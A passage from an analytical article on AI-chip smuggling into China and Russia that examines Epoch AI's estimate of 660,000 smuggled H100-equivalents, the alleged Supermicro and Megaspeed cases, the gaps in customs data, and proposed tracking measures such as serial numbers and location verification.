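Electricity use could also help settle the matter. Servers with 50,000 processors would draw more than 60 megawatts, so if Megaspeed were running them lawfully at another site, that site's electricity bills would show it.

### From alleged cases to 660,000 H100-equivalents

The Megaspeed gap is a large part of the evidence behind the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI measures this power in H100-equivalents. It compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they perform per second, so a newer chip can count as more than one H100.

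Epoch first added up the chips in alleged cases, mostly from indictments and press reports. The largest is the Supermicro case, with about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips count as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were thought to be Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s. Ten smaller cases bring the total to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

The following calculation is a simplified version of the next steps, using values near the middle of Epoch's ranges.

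1. Count only part of the two largest cases. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking three quarters of the first and half of the second reduces the total to about 191,000.
2. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch's middle value is that 80% of what is reported is accurate, which leaves 153,000.
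3. Divide by the share of smuggling that anyone detects. At 25%, the result is about 612,000.

Epoch simulated thousands of possible combinations of these values and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch bases the rate partly on those it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its 90% range is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% would give 255,000, and 80% would give 191,000.

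Dividing by 25% also quadruples the number of chips counted from each allegation. Half of the Megaspeed gap, after the 20% reduction, is 44,000 H100-equivalents, but it adds about 178,000 to the final estimate. If the missing processors are found in a Malaysian warehouse, the estimate should fall by far more than the number found.

Epoch's other estimate is based on sellers in the Chinese black market. Journalists have reported dozens of them, and Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. The full model includes the possibility of a few very large sellers and stronger demand between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked sales of the H20,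 a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period.

Epoch then averaged the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the cases of diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Averaging narrows a range because errors in the two estimates can offset each other, but these two share some of their sources. Several cases appear in both, and exaggerated press reports could make both too high. Epoch writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, but its diversion estimate alone gives a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

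Other published estimates give limited support. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, based a later estimate on that one, and Epoch's black-market model also draws on it. The three estimates are therefore similar partly because they start from similar assumptions.

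American officials gave a much lower estimate of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, which cites a July 2025 Bloomberg story. The later Supermicro indictment makes this estimate look too low. It alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average value Epoch uses for the case.

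### A $13.4 million count and a $2.5 billion allegation

In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse Liaw of directing a scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through a sham buyer in Southeast Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant, according to Gerut.

The alleged $2.5 billion in sales is about 187 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. That figure measures sales to the middleman, so some of the goods may never have reached China. But even the $510 million that the indictment explicitly traces to China is 38 times the value of C4ADS's shipments.

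If the allegation is broadly true, a search for named chips finds very little of the trade. The ratio of the two figures, about 0.5%, is not a valid estimate of the share found, because the figures cover different routes and periods, and C4ADS's 50 shipments may have no connection with Supermicro's servers. C4ADS's figure also measures declared customs values, while the Supermicro figure is a prosecutor's total that a court has not tested.

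The servers may still be in customs records despite this contrast. The sham buyer's imports may well be listed under the name of a server model, and the onward shipments may be listed as something else. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, which did appear in customs records, were worth over 300 times as much as C4ADS's shipments. The buyer had no reason to hide a delivery that was lawful at the time. Shipment records can therefore show quite well which companies in Southeast Asia receive large numbers of AI chips, yet still miss most of what leaves for China.

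Court cases fill part of this gap because investigators can obtain messages, payments and company records. In one case, prosecutors say three people used a group chat to invent buyers in Thailand and fake the certificates that name a chip's final user. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million. A company's compliance checks stopped the sale, so the servers never reached customs.

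But prosecutions are slow and selective. Gerut quotes a lawyer who says most investigations take years. Cases also tend to involve people or companies within reach of American law, while a trader who buys and sells only in Asia may not be charged. A yearly rise in indictments may reflect more investigators rather than more smuggling.

### Servers for Russia

Russia also buys restricted AI servers. Customs records show that the Indian drug company in Bloomberg's investigation exported 1,111 Dell servers worth $300 million, or about $270,000 each, to Russia in 2024.

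Ordinary servers under the same product code cost far less, so the price is strong evidence that these contained AI processors. India had not joined the sanctions coalition, so the company had little reason to conceal the sale from Indian customs. Its exports over five months were worth 22 times as much as all the shipments to China that C4ADS found over three years. A single openly declared route can add a lot to a count, so this difference doesn't mean that Russia gets more AI chips than China does.

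The export records do not show how the servers reached India or who used them in Russia. An investigator would need Indian import entries for the same models to find the supplier, and evidence from inside Russia to find the user.

A more recent route involves Malaysia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, describes Runli Tech, a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan that advertises in Russian on Telegram. In October the company offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors. It said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong and then to Russia or another country.

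An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller had the servers or found a buyer. Trade data give the offer some credibility, since they show that Runli Tech shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. If the sale went ahead, it might still be missing from Hong Kong's records, because exporters there seem to under-report sales to Russia, and from the Russian import files, which are incomplete.

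### How AI chips differ from Russia's other controlled imports

Most of the chips Russia needs for its weapons are cheap and common. Gerut cites a US congressional commission's estimate that companies sell nearly a trillion chips a year, of which AI processors are a small percentage. AI processors have several features that should make them easier to track, but trade data include only some of these features.

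Few companies make AI processors, which helps trade analysts a little because they can search for a short list of product names. It helps investigators much more because the makers' sales records can show where a chip was first sold. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Tracing a common microcontroller this way might involve several distributors with thousands of customers.

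Sales records become unreliable once a buyer lies. Lenovo recorded Hao Global's purchases as domestic sales, and no customs declaration existed until the boards left the country. A buyer with a US address may also be foreign-owned. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies are Chinese-owned. A delivery to a California address creates no export record, so only company registers and checks on the buyer could reveal that ownership.

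AI servers' high value per kilogram makes them stand out by price, as the Indian exports did, at least when the exporter declares the true value. It also makes them easy to move. The 60 boards that Hao Global sent by air were worth $10.8 million, while the same value of ball bearings would fill many trucks. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so smugglers can afford extra flights, middlemen and false papers.

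Serial numbers could be used to follow individual processors, but customs declarations normally don't include them. A declaration for ten servers therefore can't show whether they are the same ten that another country recorded. If Megaspeed's import papers and Nvidia's inventory both listed serial numbers, comparing them would produce a list of the particular chips in the gap of 50,000, and customs officers could check any processor they seized against that list. A printed number isn't enough, because labels can be replaced, as the "SANDKYAN" case shows. A number stored inside the chip is harder to replace, but reading it requires switching the chip on.

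Unlike microcontrollers, which may end up inside drones, AI processors also tend to stay in one place while they work. Thousands of them need a building with a large power supply and cooling. Trade data can show only which sites should have received chips, so someone has to visit to check. Epoch's list of alleged smuggling includes a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, so a single visit is not enough. Repeated, unannounced visits would make deception harder.

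Location verification would reduce the need for visits. In one design, a computer at a known place sends the processor a coded question that only that processor can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The method fails if the owner disconnects the processor from the internet, and a missing reply would justify an inspection but would not prove smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, may pass as part of the year-end defence bill, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*.

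Remote rental limits the usefulness of trade data most, because a Chinese company can train a model on processors that stay in Malaysia. A bearing, by contrast, is useful to a Russian factory only after it arrives. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 excludes such use, which US rules generally permitted at the time.

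The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for much of this trade in computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave data centres that already supplied Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence. To check compliance, officials need contracts and records of payments and of who used the processors. They may also need to know what the customer was computing, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.
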